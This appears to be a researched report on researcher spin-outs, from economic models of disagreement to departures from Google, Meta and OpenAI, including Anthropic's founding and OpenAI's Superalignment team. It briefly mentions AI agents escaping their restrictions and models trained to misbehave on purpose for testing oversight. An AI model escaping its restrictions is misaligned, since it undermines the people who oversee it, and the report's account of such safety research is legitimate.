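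In *Water Cooler Entrepreneurship*, Wallskog (2024) used records of millions of American workers and found that people were more likely to become entrepreneurs after working with someone who had previously led a young business. The effect occurred mostly among colleagues of the same demographic group, which tends to preserve the lower rates of entrepreneurship among women and Black Americans. The study is closer to direct evidence for the Fairchild view than a comparison of companies is, because it concerns whom people worked with.

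### Leaving because of a disagreement

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) collected the histories of leading spin-outs in cars, semiconductors and lasers, all founded by people from the same industry, to look more closely at what happened before the founders resigned. In many cases the founders had proposed an idea at their old company and failed to persuade its managers.

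At Olds Motor Works, the most successful early American car maker, the sales manager Roy Chapin and the chief engineer Howard Coffin proposed a new four-cylinder car. The owners withdrew their support at the last minute, and in 1906 the two men left to make it with another backer. About 75 years later, the laser company Spectra-Physics studied ways to improve the laser in its scanners and decided against making a miniature version. A research manager who thought the miniature laser was more promising left and founded Uniphase with two others. Their work led to hand-held scanners.

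These histories describe several kinds of disagreement. Klepper and Thompson list 13 leading semiconductor spin-outs in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986, and attribute five at least partly to a strategic disagreement about technology, including Fairchild, which Shockley's staff left to found. Seven others came mainly from conflict with management, and most of those involved a parent company from another industry or a chief executive hired from outside. The last, Zilog, came from personal tensions at Intel. Klepper and Thompson do not attribute any of the 13 to a parent company's turn toward products. This is partly because they chose only leading chip companies, which a researcher who left to do more open-ended work would not have founded.

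Studies of whole industries also found that, in several of them, the chance that a company's employees would leave to found firms rose until the company was about 14 years old, then fell. These departures were more common around the time of an acquisition or a change of chief executive. Better companies lost more employees this way, and the firms those employees founded also did better.

Klepper and Thompson built a mathematical model to explain these patterns. A team of managers has to choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best strategy, θ. The company's value is

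value = A − (θ − x)²

where A is what it would be worth with the best strategy. Because the error is squared, a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. Managers receive evidence about θ over time and tell one another what they think. The company then follows a weighted average of their opinions, and a manager with more influence has a larger weight.

If the managers agreed on how good everyone's evidence was, sharing it would bring them to the same opinion. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that one manager has better evidence than the others, who do not realise this. That manager gives this evidence more weight than the others do, so their opinions still differ. If the manager's preferred strategy differs from the company's by Δ, the manager believes the company is giving up Δ² in value. The manager leaves as soon as Δ² reaches k, the cost of organising a new firm.

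In an example with invented numbers, five managers must decide how many of a laboratory's ten teams should work on a new device. The company would be worth $100 million with the best number of teams, and its value falls by the square of any error, in millions of dollars. After a long discussion, one of the managers, an engineer, thinks the best number is eight, and the other four think it is two. Their opinions count equally, so the company assigns the average, 3.2 teams, by having one team work on the device part-time. The engineer thinks this is 4.8 teams too few, which would cost the company 4.8², or about $23 million. Starting a new firm would cost $30 million, so the engineer stays.

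Another company then buys the laboratory, and the new owners ignore the engineer. They assign two teams, six fewer than the engineer thinks right. The engineer estimates the loss from this error at $36 million, more than the cost of a new firm, and leaves, although nobody has changed their mind about the device. The model accounts for departures after an acquisition or the arrival of a new chief executive in this way.

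The model can also explain the pattern by company age. At a new company, managers have little evidence to disagree about. After many years, they have so much that even colleagues who underrate the engineer have come to nearly the same view. Disagreements large enough to make someone leave are therefore most likely in the years between.

Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissenting manager has better evidence, so their model does not show that people who leave tend to be right. They admit that this assumption practically builds the success of spin-outs into the model. In other economists' models, overconfident employees leave too. The decision depends on what the engineer believes, so an outsider cannot tell from the departure alone who had the better idea.

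The model also leaves out the value of waiting to see how the disagreement develops, any attempt by the old company to stop a competitor from forming, and the need for outside investors. Founders rarely have enough money of their own, and if investors share the managers' doubts, the engineer may have to stay at the laboratory however large the disagreement is.

In most such models the employee wants to try something new, whereas in the common story about corporate laboratories the managers want something new and the researchers want to continue what they were doing. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many spin-outs were founded by people who continued with old ideas that their employers were abandoning. In their model, managers who use one technology consider switching to another whose value they do not know, and a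 spin-out may form around either one. In one of Klepper and Thompson's laser cases, Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to keep making them. Like most founders in these studies, they continued a product rather than a programme of open-ended research.

### If the disagreement is about harm

The managers in Klepper and Thompson's model all want the company to be worth as much as possible. An employee who thinks the company is handling a dangerous technology badly may agree completely with the managers about what will make money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone expects a new product to earn $40 million and agrees that a serious accident would cost the public $2 billion. The managers think the chance of an accident is one in 1,000, so they expect $2 million of harm. An engineer thinks it is one in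 20, so she expects $100 million of harm.

The engineer and the managers are now $98 million apart, and a new firm costs $30 million. In the original model, that gap would be more than enough to make the engineer leave and found one. But unlike the engineer who wanted more teams on the device, the engineer who fears an accident can't recover the lost value by building the product elsewhere, because the old company will still release its own. A new firm that sold a safer version and took a quarter of the sales would prevent about $25 million of the expected harm, which is less than the firm would cost to start.

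Work on preventing accidents would also be harder to fund. Investors will back an engineer who might be right about a profitable device because they will share the profits. Most of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to members of the public, who do not pay the founders. The engineer may therefore seek funding from a charity, a university or a government agency, or found a company that sells something else.

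Staying can also be more attractive than it looks in the original model. If the engineer had one chance in ten of persuading the managers to halve the risk, staying would prevent $5 million of expected harm without the cost of starting a firm. An engineer with little influence might reasonably stay for that reason, and another might leave because they did not want to help make the product. The model leaves out the second motive, since its managers care only about a strategy's results and not about taking part in it.

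A disagreement about harm may also last longer than one about whether customers want a device, which sales soon settle. A product with a one-in-20 chance of causing an accident will probably cause none, and both sides can then claim they were right. People who agree on the chance of an accident may still disagree about how much risk a company may impose on others. Sharing more evidence brings the managers closer together in Klepper and Thompson's model, but it would not resolve that disagreement.

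### Does more research spending create more founders?

Babina and Howell (2024), in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, found that on average employees are more likely to found companies after their employer spends more on research and development. The common story suggests instead that researchers leave to found organisations when a company cuts back on research.

Babina and Howell combined the accounts of public companies with American census records, covering 31 states, that follow workers from one employer to the next. They looked at employees between 1990 and 2005 and checked where those employees were up to three years later. The records do not show who founded a company, so they counted the five highest earners at a company less than about three years old as its founding team. This includes some early employees who were not founders.

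Companies that spend heavily on research differ from those that do not in many other ways, so Babina and Howell compared each company with itself in periods of higher and lower research spending. They also accounted for changes in its industry and state, and for its size, sales growth and profits.

On average, 1.3 per cent of employees joined a founding team within three years. Babina and Howell report that doubling research and development spending raised this rate by 8.4 per cent. That figure extrapolates from small changes, and a strict reading of their equation gives closer to 6 per cent for a full doubling. Both figures amount to roughly one extra founder or early employee per 1,000 staff. Across the sample, they estimate that larger increases in spending led to about 8,300 additional start-ups, nearly 8 per cent of all start-ups founded by employees.

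The same study found that fewer employees founded companies after the lowest tenth of changes in spending, most of which were presumably cuts. This conflicts with the idea that cuts to research usually push people into starting firms, but does not quite refute it, because the spending figures include development as well as research. If managers moved half the budget from open-ended research to products, the total would not change and the study would not detect the shift.

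Higher research spending had no measurable effect on how many employees stayed, moved to established companies or stopped working. If research only made employees more valuable to other employers, more of them should have moved to competitors. Babina and Howell think employees more often leave with ideas that came out of the research but were of little use to their employer. The new companies tended to be in a different industry from the employees' former company. For example, two people left Google in 2006 and started a company selling agricultural insurance. By contrast, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber's was joining a competitor, and Google sued.

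This resembles the Xerox view, but with less frustration. A company that pays for more research gets more ideas, including some that do not suit it, and it may not mind much if people take those elsewhere. It also seldom profits from those ideas. In an earlier draft, Babina and Howell used the founders data of Gompers and colleagues and found that only 2.3 per cent of former employers had invested in these start-ups or bought them.

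Higher research spending may not cause all the departures, because a new technological opportunity might lead a company to spend more and its employees to start firms at the same time. To check this, Babina and Howell looked at changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to new inventions. They again found that more spending led to more founders, and the estimated effect was about five times as large. They suggest that the extra projects a company takes on because of a tax credit are less important to it, so it cares less about losing the results. They do not treat this as equivalent to an experiment, and the large difference between the two estimates is a reason not to rely much on the exact size of either.

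The 31 states did not include California or Massachusetts. Babina and Howell found that the effect came from offices and laboratories in high-tech industries, so it may well be larger in California.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to measure what the freedom to choose and publish their work is worth to researchers. He compared the job offers each biologist received, because comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading when the best ones can often get both more money and more freedom. Employers who let researchers pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower salaries.

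If researchers accept less money for this freedom, a company that takes it away has in effect cut their pay. Unless it raises their salaries to compensate, it can expect some of them to look for other jobs. This would happen even if nobody objected to the company's products or had an idea for a new firm. This explanation fits the scientists who left Bell Labs and AT&T Labs for universities better than the theories about founders do.

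Researchers vary a great deal, however, in how much they value publishing. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about jobs in industry that allowed or restricted it. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less extra pay than those who published to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more. A company that restricts publishing may therefore lose its strongest researchers first, although the survey asked about jobs the scientists were considering and did not track what they did.

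Start-ups can also attract people without matching large companies' salaries. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that highly able graduates at start-ups earned about 20 per cent less than similar graduates at established firms. They valued autonomy and the chance to work on new technology. Some may also have hoped to make more money later, since start-ups often offer shares. The research covers people who join start-ups, and founders may have different motives.

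### Who is missing from the samples

Most of this research counts companies, and often only companies that raised money. The database that Gompers and colleagues used left out firms whose early money came only from private individuals or other corporations. Fairchild Semiconductor, which started with a loan from Fairchild Camera, would probably have been left out. Gompers and colleagues also classified founders by their last employer, so someone who left a laboratory, spent two years at a university and then started a company would not count as coming from the laboratory.

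Babina and Howell's census records cover new companies with or without outside investors, but contain little information about people who left business altogether. In the 2018 draft, they explain that the database they used to date new firms does not cover non-profits or government bodies, so these fall into a group of employers of unknown age. A researcher who founded a charity would be in the same group as one who took a job with a state agency.

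These gaps matter especially for Bell Labs. The founders database includes the 60 teams that left AT&T to start venture-backed companies, but it would not include Peter Shor's move to MIT. Anyone who relied on that database would conclude that people left AT&T mainly to start businesses. Interviews in newspapers and physics magazines suggest that they left for universities, but those interviews mostly miss the founders.

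Very little of the data records why people left. *Jewels in the crown*, a study based on interviews with founding teams, notes that few researchers have examined the motives of employees who become founders. One co-founder in that study wanted "a lot of challenge" and did not want to do the same thing every day, a motive distinct from frustration with bureaucracy or disagreement about strategy. Founders' accounts are imperfect, but without them researchers can only infer motives from the type of company people left and the type they started.

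The samples are also fairly old. The founders database stops in 1999 and Babina and Howell's census records in 2008, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Even an up-to-date database of venture-backed start-ups would miss many departures over safety. It would leave out people who resigned because they thought their employer was being reckless and then went to charities or universities. Anyone in that group who later raised money for a company would appear as an ordinary founder.

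## 2017 to 2026: AI researchers who left Google, Meta and OpenAI to start companies

Many researchers have left AI labs to start companies for reasons that had little to do with safety. Some wanted to release a product their employer was holding back, as Geschke and Warnock had at Xerox PARC. Others wanted to continue research their employer had lost interest in. Both groups are useful to compare with the researchers who left over safety, because all of them worked at the same few companies in the same years.

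### The eight authors of the transformer paper

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Most language systems at the time read a sentence word by word and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. For each word, it weights every word in the sentence by relevance and uses the weights to combine information from them. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a trained model can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". The calculations for different words can run at the same time, so engineers can spread them over many chips and train much larger models.

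All eight authors have since left Google. Illia Polosukhin had gone before they finished the paper, and Llion Jones, the last to leave, went in 2023. VentureBeat listed their positions in March 2024, when seven of them met at a conference:

| Author | Position in March 2024 | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founder, Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founder, Cohere | Language models for businesses |
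| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founder, Essential AI | AI models |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founder, Essential AI | AI models |
| Llion Jones | Co-founder, Sakana AI | AI research in Tokyo |
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founder, NEAR Protocol | Blockchain software |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founder, Inceptive | Design of RNA medicines |
| Lukasz Kaiser | Technical staff, OpenAI | Language models |

"Attention Is All You Need," Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, had eight authors. They left the company gradually, over about six years, and not all with the same aims. NEAR and Inceptive entered different industries from Google's, as did many of the start-ups that Babina and Howell traced to companies that spend heavily on research. Character.AI and Cohere sold products much closer to what Google was developing. Google had published the transformer's design, so the founders could use it without taking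 any secrets.

### Noam Shazeer and the chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and worked on spelling correction for its search engine, according to Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*. He moved into AI research in 2012. After the transformer paper, he and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, worked on a chatbot that Google called Meena and, in a later version, LaMDA. Shazeer wanted to release it to the public, but Google's managers would not approve.

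Shazeer left in 2021, frustrated that Google was so slow to turn the chatbot into a product (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). He probably also wrote an anonymous memo, later leaked, that described the company as too bureaucratic and too averse to risk. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seemed to prove him right. Google's defenders reply that a company with billions of users and large profits to protect cannot take the same risks as a start-up. Shazeer wanted a product sooner than his employer did, which is the opposite of the complaint in the common story.

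Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, and both founders returned to Google.

In a hire-and-license deal, a large firm pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires its founders and some of their colleagues. The start-up remains a separate company and can pass the fee on to its investors. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its customers and debts, and competition authorities may review the purchase first. A large firm that makes a hire-and-license deal can argue that it hasn't bought a company, so there is no merger to review, although regulators may disagree. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection earlier in 2024, as had Amazon with Adept.

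Xerox had licensed its Ethernet patents to Metcalfe for $1,000 after he left, whereas Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from a company that its former employees had started. Most of that money was presumably for bringing Shazeer back, since Google already had its own chatbots and language models.

Google made Shazeer co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models, but in June 2026 he left again, this time to lead research on model architecture at OpenAI. He said only that the decision had been difficult and that he was proud of Google's team. 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of his career, blames Google's bureaucracy. It reports that several departments still had to review each new chat product, which could take months, and that Google had deleted some of his controversial internal posts. Kahn heard similar complaints from other staff,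 but notes that Shazeer has not given his reasons. Kahn thinks money is an unlikely explanation, because Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal.

Days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Neither man has explained his move. Kahn suspects that Shazeer left because Google was too slow with products, and that Jumper, whom he has interviewed many times, saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Science had become less of a priority at Google DeepMind as it moved toward products after the release of ChatGPT.

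These two departures came about six weeks before Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, when another executive took over daily operations (Fortune, 2026). Klepper and Thompson found that founders often leave around the time of a change of chief executive, but that does not explain these departures. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to trouble that had built up before the reorganisation.

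### Yann LeCun and Meta's research laboratory

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta fits the common story much better. LeCun set up Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. In 2025 several former employees told Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" because Meta favoured commercial AI teams over long-term research. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October, and LeCun's plan to leave became public in November, according to Fortune (2025).

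LeCun also disagreed with Meta about technology. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers such models a dead end and left to build "world models". A world model takes a description of a situation and a possible action, and predicts the situation that would follow. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. A model can't predict every pixel of a video, because each leaf on a tree moves unpredictably, so LeCun wants it to learn a simpler description that leaves out such details and predict that instead.

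Yann LeCun is executive chairman of his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is based in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported in December, before the company had launched, that he was seeking money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. AMI raised more than $1 billion at about that valuation in March 2026. It plans to build models that learn from cameras and other sensors, for uses such as analysing designs for aircraft parts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that takes notes for doctors. According to the Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, AMI plans to remain a research organisation and does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

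Meta had shifted its priorities towards products, and LeCun continued research that it no longer favoured. It is hard to say how far this shift caused him to leave. Meta's products depended on a technology that LeCun thought would fail, so they might have parted even if FAIR's budget had been safe. Thompson and Chen's model covers cases like this, in which people split over which technology to pursue. LeCun might also have continued to put up with the disagreement, as he had for several years, if Meta had left FAIR alone.

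"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" introduced Meta's language model in 2023, and more than half of the researchers who wrote the paper left within months. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded Mistral, a French company that sells language models. They left a research laboratory to make a product, although the departures can look like further evidence of researchers fleeing a commercial employer.

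LeCun is very unlikely to have left over safety concerns. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed badly designed software for recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. He also does not seem to have left in anger, since Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reports that he suggested Meta might become one of AMI's first customers.

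The Bell Labs physicists who wanted to continue long-term research mostly went to universities. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University, but he could also get investors to fund research on a scale that few universities could match. It is unclear how long those investors will wait. Five years without a product just about fits the usual life of a venture capital fund, but LeCun has said world models may take about a decade to mature.

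### Thinking Machines and the founders who went back

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. She then founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion, the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history, at a valuation of $12 billion. That October it released its first product, Tinker, which helps developers fine-tune existing models (train them further for a particular task).

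Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's startup, left for Meta late in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI hired back two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. At least two other researchers were leaving by the next day, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Murati had dismissed Zoph that week. The company reportedly cited his conduct, but Zoph denies this and says Murati had learned he was planning to leave. Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph as technology chief (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup*, 2026).

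A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also said some staff had been frustrated at not knowing what products the company would make, though this had improved. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to work under Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, instead of its head of research. They may have wanted to build products sooner than Thinking Machines would let them. Simo may also have wanted to hurt a competitor that was trying to raise money, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

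Zoph had left OpenAI again by June, after running its sales to businesses, and in August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026).

Thinking Machines survived the departures and released its first large model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a transformer with 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parts, so it uses 41 billion parameters at a time, or about 4 per cent. Shazeer had helped to develop this method at Google. Anyone can download and adapt the model. In November the company announced a smaller successor designed to be easier to customise (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*).

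Investors still seem to want a share of Thinking Machines Lab. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put its valuation at $40 billion or more, over three times its July 2025 valuation. But *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported in November that a third of the team had left.

In June 2026, Murati argued that there were too few structural checks on AI, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). She was also demonstrating her company's new system at the time, and she had not given this concern as her reason for leaving OpenAI.

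### Capital and pay compared with the 1980s

3Com raised its first million dollars or so in 1981. Thinking Machines' first round was about 500 times as large, adjusted for inflation. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had also raised $1.2 billion by early December 2026 for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* lists 43 employees at Discovery Loop, so the company had raised about $28 million per employee.

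Much of this money pays for compute. Metcalfe could start by working as a consultant, and Adobe's founders could write PostScript on ordinary computers, but a company that trains large models needs thousands of specialised chips. Kahn and Goldman point out that young laboratories can use most of their chips for research because they have few customers to serve. They may still struggle to get enough chips, since the chip maker Nvidia gives priority to its biggest buyers. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was also expected to provide about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion that Thinking Machines was trying to raise in September. Founders who leave a large company to be independent may therefore depend on a supplier that is also a major shareholder.

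In the 1960s Fairchild's staff left for start-ups partly to get cheap share options. AI start-ups still offer shares that may become very valuable, but established companies can now make researchers rich straight away. Meta has reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and even billions. Google and Meta have also given researchers shares that vest unusually fast, sometimes within months.

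Suppose a start-up offers a researcher shares that will be worth $40 million if it succeeds, and the researcher thinks it has a one in five chance. On average the shares are worth $8 million, and the money may take years to arrive. A large company such as Meta can beat that by offering $10 million in publicly traded shares that vest within a year. The researcher might still choose the start-up for the work, as the graduates in the ESMT Berlin study did, but could give up far more pay than they did.

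Hire-and-license deals also make it less risky to found or fund a company. If a start-up attracts few customers but has a strong team, a large firm may pay for its technology and rehire its founders. Xerox had no such way to bring back Metcalfe or Warnock. Shazeer returned to Google after about three years, and Zoph to OpenAI within about sixteen months, so a researcher who leaves an AI company to start another may now return before ordinary shares would have vested.

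## 2019 to 2024: OpenAI's commercial turn and the departure of safety researchers

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they did not want large companies to control the most powerful AI. By 2024 it had investors and a very popular product, and many of the people it had hired to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe had resigned. The common story seems to fit OpenAI better than it fits Shockley's laboratory or PARC, though Dario Amodei, who led the group that left to found Anthropic, denies that they were objecting to products. The people who resigned in 2024 gave several different reasons.

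### From a non-profit to a company with investors

OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and to make sure everyone benefited. Donors including Elon Musk had pledged $1 billion. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) explains why its leaders thought they needed more. The most impressive systems took enormous amounts of compute, and computing for the programs that played the video game Dota 2 probably cost millions of dollars. Competitors such as Google owned cloud computing businesses, so they did not have to pay market rates. Researchers were expensive too. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. Musk, at first the largest donor, reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018.

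In March 2019 OpenAI, which then had about 100 people, moved most of its staff into a new company that could take investors' money and give employees something like shares. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Investors in start-ups rarely make 100 times their money, so the non-profit would gain from the cap only if OpenAI became extremely valuable.

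The non-profit's board kept control of the company. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

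Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's only cloud provider, so some of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. OpenAI (2019) conceded in its announcement of the deal that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that OpenAI would not license anything if that went against the mission. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, had never believed that the founders were acting for the good of mankind and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

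OpenAI changed its focus within about a year anyway. In 2020 it finished GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and soon afterwards launched its first commercial product, a service that let other companies' software send text to the model and get a reply. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Two months later Microsoft made a much larger investment. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents describing the deal, reported that OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than Microsoft invested. But the non-profit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023.

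OpenAI's own announcements are good evidence that its priorities shifted toward products. It is harder to establish whether people left because of this.

### The researchers who founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set OpenAI's research direction with Sutskever. According to OpenAI (2020), the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". This statement is the best evidence from the time that the common story is true of this group, although it is OpenAI's account of what the leavers had told it. The parting was friendly, at least in public. Altman looked forward to a "collaborative relationship", and Amodei told the staff that he was proud of their work together.

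About a dozen others left, including Amodei's sister Daniela. Their company, Anthropic, raised $124 million in May 2021. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.

Anthropic's founders first explained their departure by describing what they wanted to do next. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes Daniela Amodei as saying in 2022 that they wanted to get the group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 a group within OpenAI had held two strong beliefs. In a late 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that in the same period he had come to think that models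 would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, and that safety research was important alongside this. OpenAI was coming to accept the first idea and had always talked about the second, but Amodei had his own view of how a company should put the second into practice.

In the same interview he said that his disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, so that safety was more than something a company talked about because it helped with recruiting. He called the common explanation that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal false, though he conceded that there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also rejected the claim that the group had disliked commercialisation, since he had helped to build GPT-3 and to commercialise it.

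This denial contradicts Waters and Kruppa less than it seems to. They reported differences over direction after the investment, and Amodei could have argued about the terms of the deal without opposing it. Anthropic's later conduct also supports him. By September 2023 it was selling a chatbot, Claude, and had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, which a group opposed to commercial investment on principle would hardly have done. However, Amodei has a good reason to deny that he objected to Microsoft's investment, because his own company depends on money from Amazon.

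The most detailed account of the quarrel, published by the Wall Street Journal in 2026 and carried by To Vima, draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. According to eWeek's summary, *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Dario Amodei nearly resigned when Brockman suggested raising money by selling access to AGI to Russia and China. Altman had promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him, but Amodei later discovered a private understanding that they could fire him. In 2020 Altman accused both Amodeis of organising criticism of him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. The Decoder, citing the same account, adds that Dario Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined and that personal grievances and questions of status worsened the conflict.

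Amodei reportedly said he would stay only if he could report directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman again. OpenAI refused both conditions. If products or Microsoft had been his main grievance, he would probably have included them in his conditions, though reporting to the board might also have given him more say over decisions about both. Shockley's staff had likewise asked Beckman for a different manager, not for the return of the transistor programme.

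In June 2026 Amodei gave a blunter explanation in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). He said there had been disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that he could not trust the people in charge and that their values were not what they claimed. Business Today (2026), summarising the interview, still wrote that he left over safety and governance.

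The polite farewell of 2020 and the accusation of 2026 are both imperfect evidence, because people who resign usually say something gracious, and by 2026 the two companies were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. But the accusation is consistent with the conditions that Amodei reportedly set in 2020. Most likely, Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to handle dangerous technology and stopped trusting them to keep their word. They argued about the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's release, among other things.

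They also didn't continue research that OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI kept making its models larger and employing safety researchers, so for several years the two organisations did much the same work.

Founding a competitor does not stop the old company from releasing its products, which is a problem for anyone who leaves over a danger to the public. Amodei told Fridman that arguing with a boss who has a different vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave and run a "clean experiment". He argued that if a new company's practices attract customers and researchers, other companies will copy them, which he called a "race to the top". This argument gives researchers who worry about safety a reason, missing from economists' models of disagreement, to start a successful business.

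### The Superalignment team and its compute

OpenAI hired more safety researchers after Amodei's group left, and in July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers and adjusting the model to produce answers that score well. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad. A person can judge a summary of a news article, but might miss a flaw hidden in a million lines of code by a system more capable than any programmer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that the company had no way to control such a system and that one might arrive within the decade. Sutskever led the new team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the problem.

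The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to put it to work. To get there it would have to:

- train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers
- search the model's behaviour, and its internal workings, for signs of trouble
- train some models to misbehave on purpose and check that its methods caught them.

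All of this involves training and running large models, so the team could do little without chips. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips then and doubled the number every year, it would have 80,000 after three years, and the team's 2,000 would be only 2.5 per cent of the total. One person told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI also never told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2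 per cent a year at first and most of it in the final year.

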